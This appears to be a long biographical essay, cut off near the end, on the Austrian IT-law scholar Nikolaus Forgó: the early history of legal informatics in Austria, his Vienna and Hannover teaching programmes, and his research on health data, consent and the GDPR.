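# Nikolaus Forgó: A Professional Biography

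## Vienna to 2000: law studies, legal theory and a postgraduate programme

Nikolaus Forgó, born in Vienna in 1968, is an Austrian legal scholar who works on information technology, data protection and intellectual property. His official curriculum vitae, the University of Vienna's *Univ.-Prof. Dr. Nikolaus Forgó*, outlines his career. He studied law in Vienna and Paris and was an assistant at the University of Vienna's law faculty from 1990 to 2000. In 1998 he founded a postgraduate programme there in information and media law, which he still heads. He held a chair in Hannover from 2000 to 2017. In October 2017 he returned to Vienna as professor of IT and intellectual property law, and now heads the university's Department of Innovation and Digitalisation in Law. He has sat on Austria's Data Protection Council since 2018 and on its AI Advisory Board since December 2023.

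His title in Hannover was professor of IT law and legal informatics. IT law is the law on information technology, including rules on data protection, software contracts, online trade and copyright. Legal informatics is harder to define because German speakers use their word for it, Rechtsinformatik, in two senses.

### Legal informatics and its Austrian beginnings

In the narrower sense, legal informatics studies how computers can store, analyse or apply law, for example in a search engine for court judgments. In the wider sense, it also covers the law that governs computers, such as the rules on what a company may do with its customers' data. Austrian officials mixed the two from the start. In *Die Anfänge der Rechtsinformatik in Österreich*, Winter recalls his time in the Federal Chancellery's computing coordination around 1970, when the official view of the field hardly went beyond data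 protection and legal documentation.

Forgó and Holzweber wrote about this period in *Von der Bedeutung des Netzwerkens in der frühen Rechtsinformatik in Österreich*, which draws on ministry files, a personnel file in the university archive and interviews with participants. The article appeared in a volume for the eightieth birthday of Friedrich Lachmayer, a civil servant and legal theorist who is one of its main subjects. Its tone is therefore warm, but readers can check most of the story through its archive references.

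In 1972 Leo Reisinger, a lawyer and statistician at the University of Vienna, described two possible uses for computers in law. They could serve as legal databases or as an "Urteilsautomat", a machine that analyses norms and applies them to cases. One early attempt at such a machine was a program that Hans Pircher wrote in 1967 for a dissertation at Vienna's Hochschule für Welthandel (a business college). It produced official decisions on first applications for student grants. Automating the application of law in general proved very difficult, because somebody first has to turn the legal text into a form that a machine can process.

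Reisinger and Lachmayer worked on that preparation in the 1970s, and their method is an example of legal informatics in the narrower sense. They first broke up the text of a statute into a table, which recorded each norm's rank, its date, the conditions under which it applied, and whether it valued the behaviour in question positively, negatively or neutrally. They then made a block diagram, which treats the law as a procedure and arranges its parts chronologically. They called each block a stage, and each route through the stages a variant.

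For their demonstration, Lachmayer and Reisinger chose Articles 41 to 49 of the Austrian constitution, which govern how the federation makes statutes. After a bill is introduced, the second chamber may object or let it pass, and a referendum may or may not follow. Such choices multiply the number of possible routes for a bill (three two-way choices give eight), and they counted 3,548 under the nine articles.

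The two men hoped their method would serve as a decision aid. It would lay out the variants of a draft law so that the legislature could compare their consequences and choose, and outsiders could see the political choice behind the text. After they presented the method at a seminar on 8 March 1974, the Ministry of Justice recorded an interest in the long term, but added that the complexity had probably confused the practitioners present, including those from the supreme courts.

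The database had better prospects. The parliamentary question *EDV-Versuchsprojekt Verfassungsrecht* (Pelikan, Ermacora and Kaufmann, 1973) describes a project that the Chancellery ran with IBM Austria from 15 November 1970 to 15 November 1972. It was meant to test whether computers could store and retrieve legal material, with constitutional law as the test case. Lachmayer led the working group on the theory of norms. The government's reply to an earlier question, also titled *EDV-Versuchsprojekt Verfassungsrecht* (Austrian Federal Chancellor, 1972), lists constitutional provisions, Constitutional Court decisions and legal literature among the material. It also mentions a thesaurus and automatic "formal derogation", in which a computer identifies the provisions that a later law has expressly repealed.

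It is less clear than the usual account suggests how much of the project survives in Austria's present legal database, the Rechtsinformationssystem des Bundes (RIS). Forgó and Holzweber call the project a forerunner of the RIS, but the Austrian Federal Chancellor's *EDV-Versuchsprojekt Verfassungsrecht* (1973) told parliament that the stored data were incomplete and had never been meant for practical use. Winter attributes the decision not to continue to cost, since a single screen workstation came to about 250,000 schillings before any data entry. The Chancellery itself did not plan to continue the project, but the Austrian Federal Chancellor (1976) reported that the software was available to federal offices and that the Ministry of Justice had built on the experience for its documentation of Supreme Court judgments.

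Weichsel, in *Das RIS im Wandel der Zeit*, dates the first internal work on RIS to the early 1980s and the cabinet decision to fund it to 7 October 1986. Winter dates the start of the project to 1989, under Lachmayer. Weichsel's chronology is more detailed and records legal texts in the system from 1984, so 1989 is probably when Lachmayer took charge. The public has been able to search RIS online for free since June 1997, and the version of the federal law gazette published there has been the legally binding one since 2004. RIS is therefore connected to the 1970s mainly by experience and people, especially Lachmayer, and much less by the original data.

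The universities were slower than the ministries to accept legal informatics. Reisinger taught it at Vienna through the 1970s and tried three times to become a professor there. The law faculty postponed his first application indefinitely in June 1976; one objection in the minutes was that he worked mainly in legal informatics. He then applied to the faculty of social and economic sciences, where Uwe Pape, a Berlin computer scientist, supported him, arguing that legal informatics was a branch of informatics, not of legal scholarship. The professors rejected him in March 1977 by 13 votes to 11, with two invalid ballots. An unofficial trial vote had produced ten votes in favour and one abstention, and Forgó and Holzweber could not explain the reversal from the files. Reisinger withdrew his third application in 1979, took a chair in Munich in 1980 and died in a mountain accident in 1985.

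For decades afterwards, the two authors write, legal informatics in Austria often remained a "hobby" of associate professors whose real post was in a core legal subject. In their account, Vienna created a proper link between the digital and legal worlds only in 2017, with the department that Forgó now heads, and he has an obvious interest in that reading. Winter describes the intervening years a little more favourably, noting that a working group at the University of Vienna has organised a regular international symposium on legal informatics in Salzburg since 1997.

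### Studies, doctorate and legal theory

Forgó came to computers and law from legal theory. He studied law in Vienna and Paris, according to his biographies. The University of Luxembourg's *Nikolaus Forgó*, written while he was in Hannover, also lists philosophy. The Vienna curriculum vitae does not, but it is labelled an extract, so the two do not contradict each other.

According to the Luxembourg biography, he also became a doctor of law in 1997 with a dissertation on legal theory. Rudolphina's *Artificial intelligence and law*, an interview in the University of Vienna's magazine, gives the same year. Neither the Vienna nor the Luxembourg biography gives the dissertation's title or supervisor. A likely candidate is Forgó (1997), *Recht sprechen. Zur Theorie der Sprachlichkeit des Rechts*, which the university's publication database files under legal theory. The main title is a pun, since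 "Recht sprechen" ordinarily means to administer justice but literally means "to speak law". The subtitle translates as "On the theory of the linguistic nature of law". The identification is an inference from the matching year and subject, as the database entry does not call the work a dissertation.

In the same year he published a short piece on a related theme, *Wie das Recht zur Sprache kommt* (roughly "how law finds its voice"), in the Austrian journal *Juridikum* (Forgó, 1997).

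By then he had written a book with the legal philosopher Alexander Somek, *Nachpositivistisches Rechtsdenken*, or "post-positivist legal thought" (Somek and Forgó, 1996). The university database credits it to both men and lists it at 386 pages. A library record at the Austrian Academy of Sciences lists the subtitle, "content and form of positive law", and the publisher, WUV in Vienna.

"Positive law" is law that somebody has enacted or otherwise laid down, and legal positivism is the view that this is all the law there is, whatever its moral merit. Somek explains the "post" in the title in *Was ist nachpositivistisches Rechtsdenken?*, a text that grew out of a lecture in Berlin in November 2019. He writes that post-positivist legal thinking begins when people stop believing in what legal method can achieve intellectually, and he finds early forms of it in American legal realism and the German-speaking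 Free Law movement. The Free Law critics accused established legal scholars of a trick: they summarised legal rules in abstract concepts and then used those concepts to derive new rules that had never gone into the summary. Somek wrote this more than two decades after the book, and Forgó may not have held exactly the same view in 1996. Forgó did stay with the subject. Forgó and Somek (2006), *Nachpositivistisches Rechtsdenken*, is a chapter under the old title in a handbook of new legal theories that reached its third edition in 2020.

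If the rules of legal reasoning do not lead reliably from a statute to one correct decision, an "Urteilsautomat", a machine that follows those rules, will not reliably reach one either, however well someone has formalised the text.

### The assistantship and Lachmayer's seminars

Forgó held his assistantship from 1990 to 2000 and received his doctorate about seven years into it. His curriculum vitae omits the department that employed him, but the database entries for his publications of 1996 and 1997 list him in the Department of Roman Law and Antique Legal History. So does the entry for Forgó-Feldner and Forgó (2000), *Norm und Entscheidung* ("norm and decision"), a 358-page book he wrote with Birgit Forgó-Feldner. The university classes that book, too, as legal theory.

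At the same time, he looked after the faculty's computers. His curriculum vitae gives his title as "IT representative", the University of Vienna's *Press Information* has "IT officer", and the Luxembourg biography lists the law school's computing infrastructure among his responsibilities. These are probably three translations of one job, and none of them describes what he did in it. According to the Rudolphina interview, his personal history with the internet began in 1992, and RIS opened to the public in the year of his doctorate. A law faculty's IT officer in those years would have seen legal research move online.

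By Forgó's own account, Lachmayer's teaching connected legal theory to computing for him. In the 1990s Lachmayer held seminars at the Juridicum, the law faculty's building, on subjects including the semiotics of law (semiotics is the study of signs and how they carry meaning). According to the first footnote of Forgó's article with Holzweber, the way Lachmayer connected legal philosophy, semiotics and informatics was "karriereentscheidend", decisive for Forgó's career, because the seminars showed that questions of legal information are questions of legal theory, and vice versa.

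For example, a program like the constitutional-law database can mark a provision as repealed only if its makers know when one norm displaces another, a problem legal theorists call derogation. Lachmayer and Reisinger had to decide what the parts of a norm are before they could fill in their table. Conversely, a theory of norms that nobody can put into a table or diagram may be vaguer than its author thought. Lachmayer was particularly fond of diagrams. Winter remembers him carrying a pad everywhere and sketching whatever was under discussion, even in private conversation, including Bible passages and the I Ching. Jusletter IT's *Publikationsverzeichnis Friedrich Lachmayer* lists a constitutional history of Austria for which he drew the graphics and another scholar wrote the text.

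Forgó himself signed the statement containing the words "decisive for his career", although it is the kind of generous statement common in birthday volumes. It fits what he was publishing at the time. He was writing a theory of law as language, so he had good reason to attend seminars on law as a system of signs. The footnote does not say that Lachmayer supervised the thesis.

### The postgraduate programme

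The same footnote credits Lachmayer with a large share in the Vienna postgraduate programme. Its authors, writing as those responsible for the programme, say that many of the programme's theoretical foundations came up in his seminars and that he supported it from the beginning as a teacher, adviser, reviewer and source of ideas and contacts.

In 1971, Reisinger suggested that Austria consider legal informatics as a postgraduate study or as an elective in the new law curriculum. Graz and Salzburg set up courses in the 1980s, before Vienna did.

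Sources differ by a year on when the programme started. The curriculum vitae, the press biography and the Luxembourg biography all say that Forgó founded it in 1998. The article he wrote with Holzweber says it has existed since 1999, and the University of Vienna's *Einladung zur 20-Jahr-Feier* (2019) is for a twentieth-anniversary celebration on 20 September of that year. The simplest explanation is that he set it up in 1998 and teaching began in 1999, though none of these texts says so. He had left for Hannover by the end of 2000 and ran the programme for most of its first two decades while holding a chair in another country.

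Its first name was "Informationsrecht und Rechtsinformation", information law and legal information, which put both senses of legal informatics on the label. A relaunch in 2011/12 turned it into "Informations- und Medienrecht", information and media law. The computer as a tool of lawyers disappeared from the title, and it now takes up a small part of the teaching. The University of Vienna's *Informations- und Medienrecht* (2024), the course brochure, sets out ten compulsory modules:

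| Compulsory module | Credits |
|---|---|
| Private law of information and media | 10 |
| European and public law | 6 |
| Basics of information technology | 5 |
| Media economics | 4 |
| Theory, history and terminology | 3 |
| Legal information systems and electronic legal communication | 2 |
| Criminal law and IT forensics | 2 |
| Data protection and data security | 2 |
| Media and broadcasting law | 2 |
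| Telecommunications law | 2 |

A master's thesis and its defence are worth another 20 credits. Students also take one of five three-credit electives, one of which covers AI in law. The University of Vienna's *Informations- und Medienrecht* (2019) had offered four electives.

The degree is a Master of Laws (LL.M.) worth 60 European credits, the equivalent of a year of full-time study. It takes two semesters, or three for students with jobs. Teaching is in German, on two weekends a month from October to July, plus some intensive weeks. The thesis topics are practical. The University of Vienna's *Masterthesen am Universitätslehrgang Informations- und Medienrecht* lists theses from 2012/13 on the copyright protection of programming languages and on how IT contracts compare with the Austrian standard for building contracts.

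The anniversary invitation names Holzweber as the contact for programme management, and he and Forgó have also made the course a base for research into the field's history. In 2011 they co-edited a book on the beginnings of computing in Austrian law and administration. According to a podcast listing on Metacast, the programme held a memorial symposium for Reisinger, who would have turned 80 in February 2024, and Lachmayer was among the speakers. Holzweber's slides for the symposium, *„Elektronengehirne“ in Recht und Verwaltung der 1970er Jahre*, end with Reisinger's 1971 proposal for postgraduate studies.

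The panel at the twentieth-anniversary party had also looked back, repeating a symposium from 2000, "Chaos Control", on the internet as the dark side of law. The panellists included Werner Robert Svoboda, who had given the Vienna law faculty's first lectures on legal informatics in 1970 and 1971.

Graduates of the course founded an association, IT-LAW.AT, which organises events with the programme. According to the University of Vienna's *IT-Law Update* (2024), the two also work together on further training for graduates because information law changes so quickly. The 2019 brochure was aimed at lawyers. According to the 2024 brochure, the course also admitted graduates of other suitable subjects, but the law brochure that the University of Vienna (2025) issued in November again mentions only law graduates. That brochure lists the newspaper *Die Presse*, IT-LAW.AT and the Austrian broadcasting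 and telecommunications regulator as supporters, and Forgó as academic director.

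## Hannover, 2000 to 2017: the Institute for Legal Informatics and EULISP

Forgó joined the Institute for Legal Informatics (Institut für Rechtsinformatik, or IRI) at the University of Hannover in 2000. According to Niedersächsische Bibliographie's *Kilian, Wolfgang*, an entry in a regional database of people, Wolfgang Kilian founded the institute and retired in 2007. Kilian, born in Frankfurt in 1939, had become professor of civil law, business law and legal informatics at the university in 1974.

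Hannover began teaching law only in 1973, according to ZEvA's *Akkreditierungsbericht* (2025), a review of law degrees in Lower Saxony. Its law school therefore had a professor with legal informatics in his title almost from the start, while Vienna's professors were still turning Reisinger down in 1977. This may be partly because a new law school has fewer established chairs to defend.

The institute's founding year is uncertain. Descriptions of the IRI give 1983, but the KrimDok library record *Kilian, Wolfgang 1939-* lists Kilian as its head from 1978 to 2007. He may have run a smaller unit for five years before the university formally recognized it. According to *Institute of Legal Informatics, Leibniz University of Hannover (Germany)*, a partner listing on the Bulgarian website netlaw.bg, the institute "was given its grant in 1983". This sounds like a formal or financial step, which fits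 that guess.

The same listing calls the IRI the oldest institution at a German university for research on the legal problems of information and communication technology. The website of NoBIAS, a European research project, calls it the first. Both descriptions seem to come from the institute itself, but the dates at Saarland University, another early centre, are consistent with the claim. Hessel's *Das Institut für Rechtsinformatik* dates Saarland's chair of legal informatics to 1988 and its institute to some years later. It counts the chair among the first in Germany to use that name.

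According to NoBIAS, the IRI also has more than 40 staff and about ten European research projects, and is among the largest institutions of its kind in Europe. The NoBIAS text is undated, so the figures may describe the institute after Forgó left.

### The chair and the leadership of the institute

Forgó held his own chair, in IT law and legal informatics, rather than inheriting Kilian's professorship. The two overlapped for seven years.

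The institute covered both senses of legal informatics. According to netlaw.bg, it researched the requirements, applications and consequences of using computers in the legal system and in practice. It also taught IT law, the other part of Forgó's title, along with intellectual property law, which protects intangible things such as texts, inventions and brands.

According to Ständige Akkreditierungskommission's *Akkreditierungsbericht zum Akkreditierungsantrag der Leibniz Universität Hannover* (2016), an assessment of one of the institute's degrees, the university explained the combination by arguing that the internet had tied the two fields together. If somebody copies a film online, for example, copyright law determines whether the copying was lawful, but separate rules determine whether the company that carried the copy is also responsible. Because such cases often cross borders and much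 of the law comes from the EU, the university also wanted students to learn it from a European and comparative perspective. Forgó himself focused on privacy, intellectual property and data security, according to a speaker page for a May 2017 talk.

He took over the institute's leadership in 2007, the year Kilian retired. His University of Vienna curriculum vitae lists him as "head" from 2007 to 2017, while the speaker page, written when he still held the post, lists him as "co-head". "Co-head" is probably right, because a shared post could easily be shortened to "head" in a brief list of jobs, whereas someone who led an institute alone would have little reason to write "co-head".

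It is less clear who the other head or heads were. The best candidate for the last years is Christian Heinze, who held a chair of civil law and intellectual property law at the IRI, with a focus on patents and trademarks. In 2016 he was the university's contact for the assessment of the institute's bachelor's degree. However, he does not appear as a director in the assessment, and he may not have been at the institute for the whole decade.

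### EULISP, a master's course in two countries

The institute's best-known course is the European Legal Informatics Study Programme (EULISP), a one-year LL.M. for people who already have a law degree. Its own flyer describes it as one of the oldest German programmes in IT and intellectual property law.

According to the flyer, the course began in the winter semester of 1999/2000. German winter semesters start in October, and Forgó was an assistant in Vienna until 2000, so EULISP almost certainly began before he arrived. The flyer doesn't list a founder, but Kilian is the most likely one, since he was running the institute at the time. Forgó arrived with relevant experience, because classes in his own postgraduate programme in Vienna seem to have started the same year.

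A student goes through EULISP in the following steps.

1. **Admission.** Germans need the first state examination, which law students take at the end of their university studies. Applicants from abroad need a comparable law degree. Carrières Juridiques' *IT Law and Intellectual Property Law (LLM)*, a French course guide, adds that everyone must prove knowledge of at least one foreign language.
2. **The first semester, in Hannover.** Students cover copyright, trademarks and patents, media law, IT contracts, telecommunications, data protection, online trade and computer crime. They also study the European and international foundations of IT law and some basic information technology. According to Mastersportal's *IT and IP Law*, practising lawyers do part of the teaching, so that graduates can meet the demands of the job market.
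3. **The second semester, at a partner university abroad.** The stay lasts four to five months, and students continue with their master's thesis afterwards.
4. **The degree.** Graduates receive the LL.M., and the course also covers the theory requirement for the title "Fachanwalt für Informationstechnologierecht", specialist lawyer for IT law. German bar associations award such titles to practising lawyers who can show both special theoretical knowledge and practical experience in a field. EULISP supplies the theory, and a graduate still has to collect the cases.

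According to the author note for a book sold by the Swedish bookseller Akademibokhandeln, one person who took this route was born in 1994, studied law in Münster, passed the first state examination in 2018 and received a doctorate in 2023. The author also has an LL.M. in IT and intellectual property law from Hannover and KU Leuven in Belgium.

Sources give different numbers of partner universities: ten in Carrières Juridiques, eleven in Mastersportal, twelve in the flyer and in LLM GUIDE's *Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz Universität Hannover*, and fourteen in a University of Freiburg overview of LL.M. courses. Most of these texts are undated, and partnerships change over time, so each number may have been right at some point. Some counts may also include Hannover itself.

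Vienna was one of the partners. My German University's *EULISP* names it along with three others and lists what each charges for the second semester:

| Partner university | Cost of the second semester |
|---|---|
| Strathclyde, Glasgow | £811 per ten-credit module for British and EU students, £1,677 for others; at least two modules |
| KU Leuven, Brussels campus | €230 plus €54.50 per credit |
| University of London | about £2,500 |
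| Vienna | about €4,500 |

British and EU students pay the same rate, which suggests that these prices are some years old. The first semester has no tuition fee, only the general enrolment charge of a little over €400. Mastersportal lists a "tuition fee" of €870 a year, but this seems to be the enrolment charge for two semesters, since two fees of €434.91 come to €869.82.

Vienna's price is also the top of the range that LLM GUIDE gives for all partners, from nothing to €4,500. The visiting students presumably joined the postgraduate programme in information and media law. If so, Forgó was responsible for both halves of their year while he led the IRI. He is the obvious link between the two courses, though it is not known when Vienna became a partner or who arranged it.

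Forgó led or co-led the institute responsible for EULISP for ten years, and he ran a summer school that prepared students for the course. His personal contribution to EULISP is otherwise hard to measure, and there is no good evidence that he founded or redesigned it.

The degree's name has changed, much as it did in Vienna. ITM's *LL.M. programs*, an older list of LL.M. courses, calls it an "LL.M. in Legal Informatics". It is now an LL.M. in IT law and intellectual property law, and only the name of the wider programme still includes "legal informatics".

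In 2026 the course still has the same basic form, and the IRI is still the contact. *IT and IP Law*, the course's listing in Lower Saxony's degree guide, Studieren in Niedersachsen, describes two full-time semesters starting only in winter. Places are limited, and applicants need above-average examination results and enough language skills for the stay abroad. Foreign applicants could apply from 1 June to 15 July 2026. The main teaching language is German, although Mastersportal lists English. The state's guide is the safer source because Mastersportal gives the course's length as 24 months in its table of key facts but as one year in its text.

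### A bachelor's degree and a summer school

Under Forgó's leadership the institute added a bachelor's degree in the same two fields. The accreditation commission first approved it on 10 May 2011. Most German law students take no bachelor's degree and instead work towards the state examination, which judges and practising lawyers must pass. The new Bachelor of Laws (LL.B.) was for students seeking jobs that do not require the examination, such as working as a company's data protection officer or at the European Commission.

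The bachelor's course had about 20 places a year, compared with about 460 students in each year of the state examination course. The bachelor's took four years, and students had to spend the third abroad. When the reviewers visited in May 2016, all but five of the bachelor's students were also studying for the state examination. Only two classes were solely for bachelor's students. The degree had produced just two graduates by the time of the visit, but few people could have finished a four-year course so soon.

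The reviewers liked the compulsory year abroad and the close supervision, and they noted that the institute's research attracted much attention. They were less happy with the paperwork, including modules with several examinations each and rules that contradicted the module descriptions. The university fixed most of these problems. On 22 November 2016 the commission renewed the accreditation for seven years, on the single condition that the new examination rules come into force and the university publish them.

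Students were supposed to take at least two courses in IT or intellectual property law while abroad, but the university had found that very few foreign universities taught IT law. The new rules therefore let a student replace one of the courses with a four-week internship or an English-language summer school in the field, worth at least four credits.

The IRI had a summer school called IN SITU, and Summer Schools in Europe's *Law* names Forgó as course leader for the session from 20 July to 14 August 2016. Members of the institute and guest lecturers taught in English on European law, data protection, online trade, intellectual property, IT contracts and alternative licences. The programme also included sessions on biotechnology law and cloud computing, and a conference with outside speakers. Participants worked in the institute's seminar room and library.

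IN SITU was for law students who had finished their second year, doctoral candidates, employees with law degrees who wanted to specialise, and future EULISP students who wanted to get used to studying law in Germany. The €1,400 fee covered four weeks in a student dormitory, lunches on teaching days, discounted public transport and trips to places such as Berlin and Hamburg, so the teaching must have been cheap. The listing gives zero credits in one field but a certificate worth ten in the description. The description is more specific and more likely to be right, and ten credits would have satisfied the bachelor's rule.

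### Data protection officer, chief information officer and L3S

Outside the law school, Forgó was also the university's data protection officer from 2013 to 2017 and its chief information officer (CIO) from 2015 to 2017. His curriculum vitae and the speaker page both give these starting dates.

A data protection officer monitors an organisation's handling of personal data from within. The University of Göttingen's *Datenschutzbeauftragter*, written under the same state law that applies in Hannover, describes the role as supporting the university's management on data protection and working towards compliance. Leibniz Universität Hannover's *FAQ zu rechtlichen Aspekten im Umgang mit Forschungsdaten* (2018), a guide for researchers on the law of research data, offers its answers only as rough orientation. For a binding answer, researchers had to go to the university's legal department or, on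 data protection, to the data protection officer.

A chief information officer (CIO) has overall responsibility for an organisation's information technology. The powers differ between universities, and those of Forgó's post are not known. At TU Braunschweig, another university in Lower Saxony, the CIO gives or refuses final approval for entries in the register of data processing, presents draft rules to the university's leadership and senate, and reports data breaches to the state's data protection commissioner, according to its *Allocation of tasks in data protection*.

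Forgó was both CIO and data protection officer for about two years. The CIO decides which systems a university runs, and the data protection officer judges whether they comply with the law, so one person doing both may have to check his own decisions. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, allows a data protection officer to have other duties only if they create no conflict of interests. Forgó had left by then, and Hannover may have divided the work to avoid a conflict. The arrangement also had an advantage, since a lawyer in charge of IT can raise legal problems before the university buys a system. He had already combined law and computing in a similar way, on a smaller scale, as IT representative of the law faculty in Vienna.

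His curriculum vitae lists him as "director" of L3S, an interdisciplinary research centre in Hannover for computer science and related fields, from 2013 to 2017. According to the speaker page, he became a member of L3S in 2011 and joined its board in 2013. The shared starting year suggests that "director" and board member refer to the same job, and he was probably one of several directors who governed the centre together. Membership gave him, as a law professor, regular contact with computer scientists, which was useful for the medical research projects he ran from the IRI.

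In March 2017, about half a year before he left, he also joined the Digitalisation Council of Lower Saxony. His curriculum vitae still lists that membership as current.

### Departure and succession

Forgó's Hannover posts all ended in 2017, and his professorship in Vienna began that October. The University of Vienna's *Teaching overview WS17/18* lists four courses under his name for that winter: legal research, an introduction to European IT law, an undergraduate seminar on innovation, digitalisation and law, and a graduate seminar on current problems of IT law.

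The university had a new data protection officer, Simon Graupe, by January 2018. It is less clear who took over Forgó's chair. The closest match today is the IRI's chair of civil law and IT law, which Malte Kramme holds according to *Professor Dr. Malte Kramme*, an entry in the German Research Foundation's project database. The database does not describe him as Forgó's successor, and a publication list from the University of Innsbruck (2023) still has him as a professor there in July of that year. He therefore probably came to Hannover about six years after Forgó left, at the earliest, and somebody else may have held the chair in between.

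Jan Eichelberger, whose chair covers civil law, intellectual property and IT law, was probably not appointed as Forgó's successor. The University of Oldenburg's *Prof Dr Jan Eichelberger* dates his appointment in Hannover to the summer semester of 2016, more than a year before Forgó left. Eichelberger has been dean of the law school since 2023. Heinze has moved to a professorship in Heidelberg, according to Heidelberg University's *Biography*. It is not clear who took over the institute's leadership in 2017.

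Public lawyers in Hannover now work on the subject as well. The university was already planning for this in 2016, when it wanted the next holder of its vacant chair of public, international and European law to have links to infrastructure, data protection or information law. Margrit Seckelmann has been professor of public law and the law of the digital society since August 2021 and is a member of L3S, according to L3S's *Prof. Dr. Margrit Seckelmann*. DFG's *Professor Dr. Timo Rademacher* lists another chair, for public law and the law of new technologies.

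The teaching has lasted too. ZEvA's 2025 review lists four degree courses at the law school, including the LL.M. and LL.B. in IT and intellectual property law. The chairs, though, have moved back towards traditional subjects. Forgó's title, at least according to his curriculum vitae, included only IT law and legal informatics. The titles of Kramme, Eichelberger, Seckelmann and Rademacher all begin with civil or public law, as Kilian's did in 1974, and none of the four includes legal informatics.

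## Research on health data and data protection, and the co-authors

Much of Forgó's research in Hannover concerned medicine, and he rarely did it alone. The University of Vienna's *Publications Univ.-Prof. Dr. Nikolaus Forgó* lists 333 works. Of the fifty dated from 2015 to 2018, nine deal with medicine or health care, and he is the sole author of only one. He wrote most of the others with lawyers at the IRI or with large teams of doctors and engineers.

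### Why hospitals cannot simply pass on their data

A hospital treating a child for kidney cancer collects scans, blood values and tissue samples to choose a treatment. Years later, a researcher may want to use the same records to test whether a computer model could have predicted how the tumour responded. Data protection law restricts this secondary use in two ways. Purpose limitation forbids reusing personal data for a purpose incompatible with the original one. Because health data are especially sensitive, anyone who processes them also needs a special justification, often the patient's consent.

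The GDPR contains both rules. Under Article 5, organisations may collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes". Article 9 bans processing health data unless an exception applies. Explicit consent is one exception and medical treatment is another, so the hospital may not have needed consent under the GDPR to store the scans in the first place.

Under Article 5 of the GDPR, scientific research does not count as incompatible with the purpose for which data were collected, provided the researchers observe certain safeguards. They must use no more data than they need and, where the research allows it, pseudonymise the data, which means replacing names with codes and keeping the key elsewhere. Article 9 permits research without consent if EU or national law provides for it. Researchers must satisfy both articles, and Guarda and Bincoletto (2021) stress that whoever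 controls the data must first work out which legal grounds and conditions apply. Only truly anonymous data fall outside the GDPR.

The weak point of the GDPR's research exemption is its reference to national law. In *Health Research, Consent and the GDPR Exemption*, Donnelly and McDonagh (2019) call the GDPR a mixed blessing for health researchers. They argue that it states the exemption so abstractly that each member state strikes its own balance between patients and researchers. A study with hospitals in five countries may therefore have to follow five sets of rules.

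### CHIC and the earlier cancer projects

Forgó was working on this problem long before the GDPR. Forgó (2006), *Requirements for european multicentre trials including genetic data of subjects*, a talk he gave in Berlin in December 2006, presented ACGT, a cancer project with 25 partners and about €11.9 million of EU money. In his slides, he explains that personalised treatment requires doctors and researchers to have quick access to several kinds of information about a patient, much of which they could not easily get. He also contributed to p-medicine, a later project whose 2011 report on biobanks (collections of tissue and blood samples) includes a legal framework for sharing samples.

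CHIC ("Computational Horizons in Cancer") is the best example of what a lawyer does in such a consortium. It ran from 2013 to 2017 on more than €10 million, according to the University of Strathclyde's *Computational Horizons In Cancer (CHIC)*. CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, lists a coordinator in Athens and 16 other participants, including one in Hannover.

CHIC's engineers wanted to join separate computer models of cancer into larger "hypermodels". One model might simulate how tumour cells divide, another how blood vessels supply them with glucose, and a third how the growing tumour presses on the tissue around it. The team needed real patients' records to adapt and test the combined model. In *Computational Horizons In Cancer (CHIC)*, Stamatakos, Dionysiou and Misichroni (2015) write that the project would draw on clinical trials or studies of nephroblastoma (a childhood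 kidney cancer), glioblastoma (a brain tumour) and non-small cell lung cancer. The team also planned to use existing data on colon and prostate cancer.

One work package covered the legal side. Its members dealt with the legal and technical aspects of anonymisation, pseudonymisation and patients' consent. They also had to consider who holds which rights in a hypermodel when one group has written the cell model and another the blood vessel model. Because of what Stamatakos and colleagues call "legal limitations", the team planned repositories for patient data that a hospital or university could run in its own local or private cloud. That presumably made it easier for a hospital to keep its patients' records in house.

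Forgó is listed eleventh among that outline's twenty authors and is the only one from Hannover. He therefore represented the IRI, but the list doesn't show how much of the legal work he did himself. For the same workshop in Athens, he co-wrote a paper on the law and ethics of "in silico" medicine (experiments on a computer instead of a patient) with Nwankwo, Stauch and Dahi, and is listed last. He also co-wrote a paper on intellectual property with Lishchuk and Stauch, and is listed second.

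CHIC was rated "Excellent" at its final review, according to the VPH Institute's *Great advances in in silico oncology influencing cancer treatment in the future*. Its medical results are still preliminary. In *A Multidisciplinary Hyper-Modeling Scheme in Personalized In Silico Oncology*, Kolokotroni, Abler and colleagues (2024) describe a five-part model applied to patients with kidney and lung cancer and say it needs more validation. All their data had passed through the project's security framework for anonymisation, so at least this part of the legal and technical design worked in practice.

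### Consent as software

When researchers cannot anonymise data or rely on an exemption, they need the patient's consent. In *Donor's support tool*, Kondylakis, Koumakis and colleagues (2017) criticised the usual consent process as static, paper-based and organised around national borders. Forgó, Hänold and Nwankwo were among the eight authors. They reviewed European law on the reuse of tissue and data, classified the types, scopes and formal requirements of consent, and considered what these meant for an electronic tool.

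They then built the Donor's Support Tool, which connects researchers with the people whose tissue and data they want to use, and helps those people make their own informed decisions. The paper's keywords include "dynamic consent", an arrangement in which a donor can answer new requests and change earlier answers over time, instead of signing once. They compared the tool with six others and scored it highest for functionality, security and "intelligence". It was also the only free and open-source tool. The ranking is weak evidence because they did the scoring themselves. They also report that people at a clinic where the tool was installed on trial appreciated the smoother workflow, which is somewhat better evidence, but only from one place.

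The legal thinking behind such tools is easier to follow in a report for MyHealthAvatar, a related EU project to build a platform where people could store and share their own health data. Forgó edited the report, *Understanding the Legal and IPR regime in MyHealthAvatars* (2015), and wrote it with Stauch, Jensen, Dahi and Lishchuk. They list several advantages of on-screen consent. Users can click on a difficult term for an explanation, answer multiple-choice questions that check whether they have understood, and read everything at home without a doctor waiting for a signature. The platform can ask again by email if somebody later proposes a new use of the data, and users can withdraw consent more easily.

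Some of the difficulties were legal. Under the EU directive that preceded the GDPR, a ticked box could count as explicit consent, but Polish, German and Greek law generally required written consent. The lawyers therefore suggested offering paper forms to users in such countries. They also worried about coercion by insurers, employers and family members. For a user whose spouse demands to see the records, they proposed a panic button that would block access and make the block look like a technical fault.

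The directive already allowed some medical research without consent, but in the report Forgó and his colleagues recommended that the platform always ask for consent, so that users would trust it.

### "My health data—your research"

Forgó had been much less confident about consent a few months earlier. His article on the subject, Forgó (2015), *My health data—your research*, appeared in *International Data Privacy Law* in February 2015, while the EU was still negotiating the GDPR. The slides of a talk with the same title and subtitle, Forgó (2014), *My Health Data*, outline the argument.

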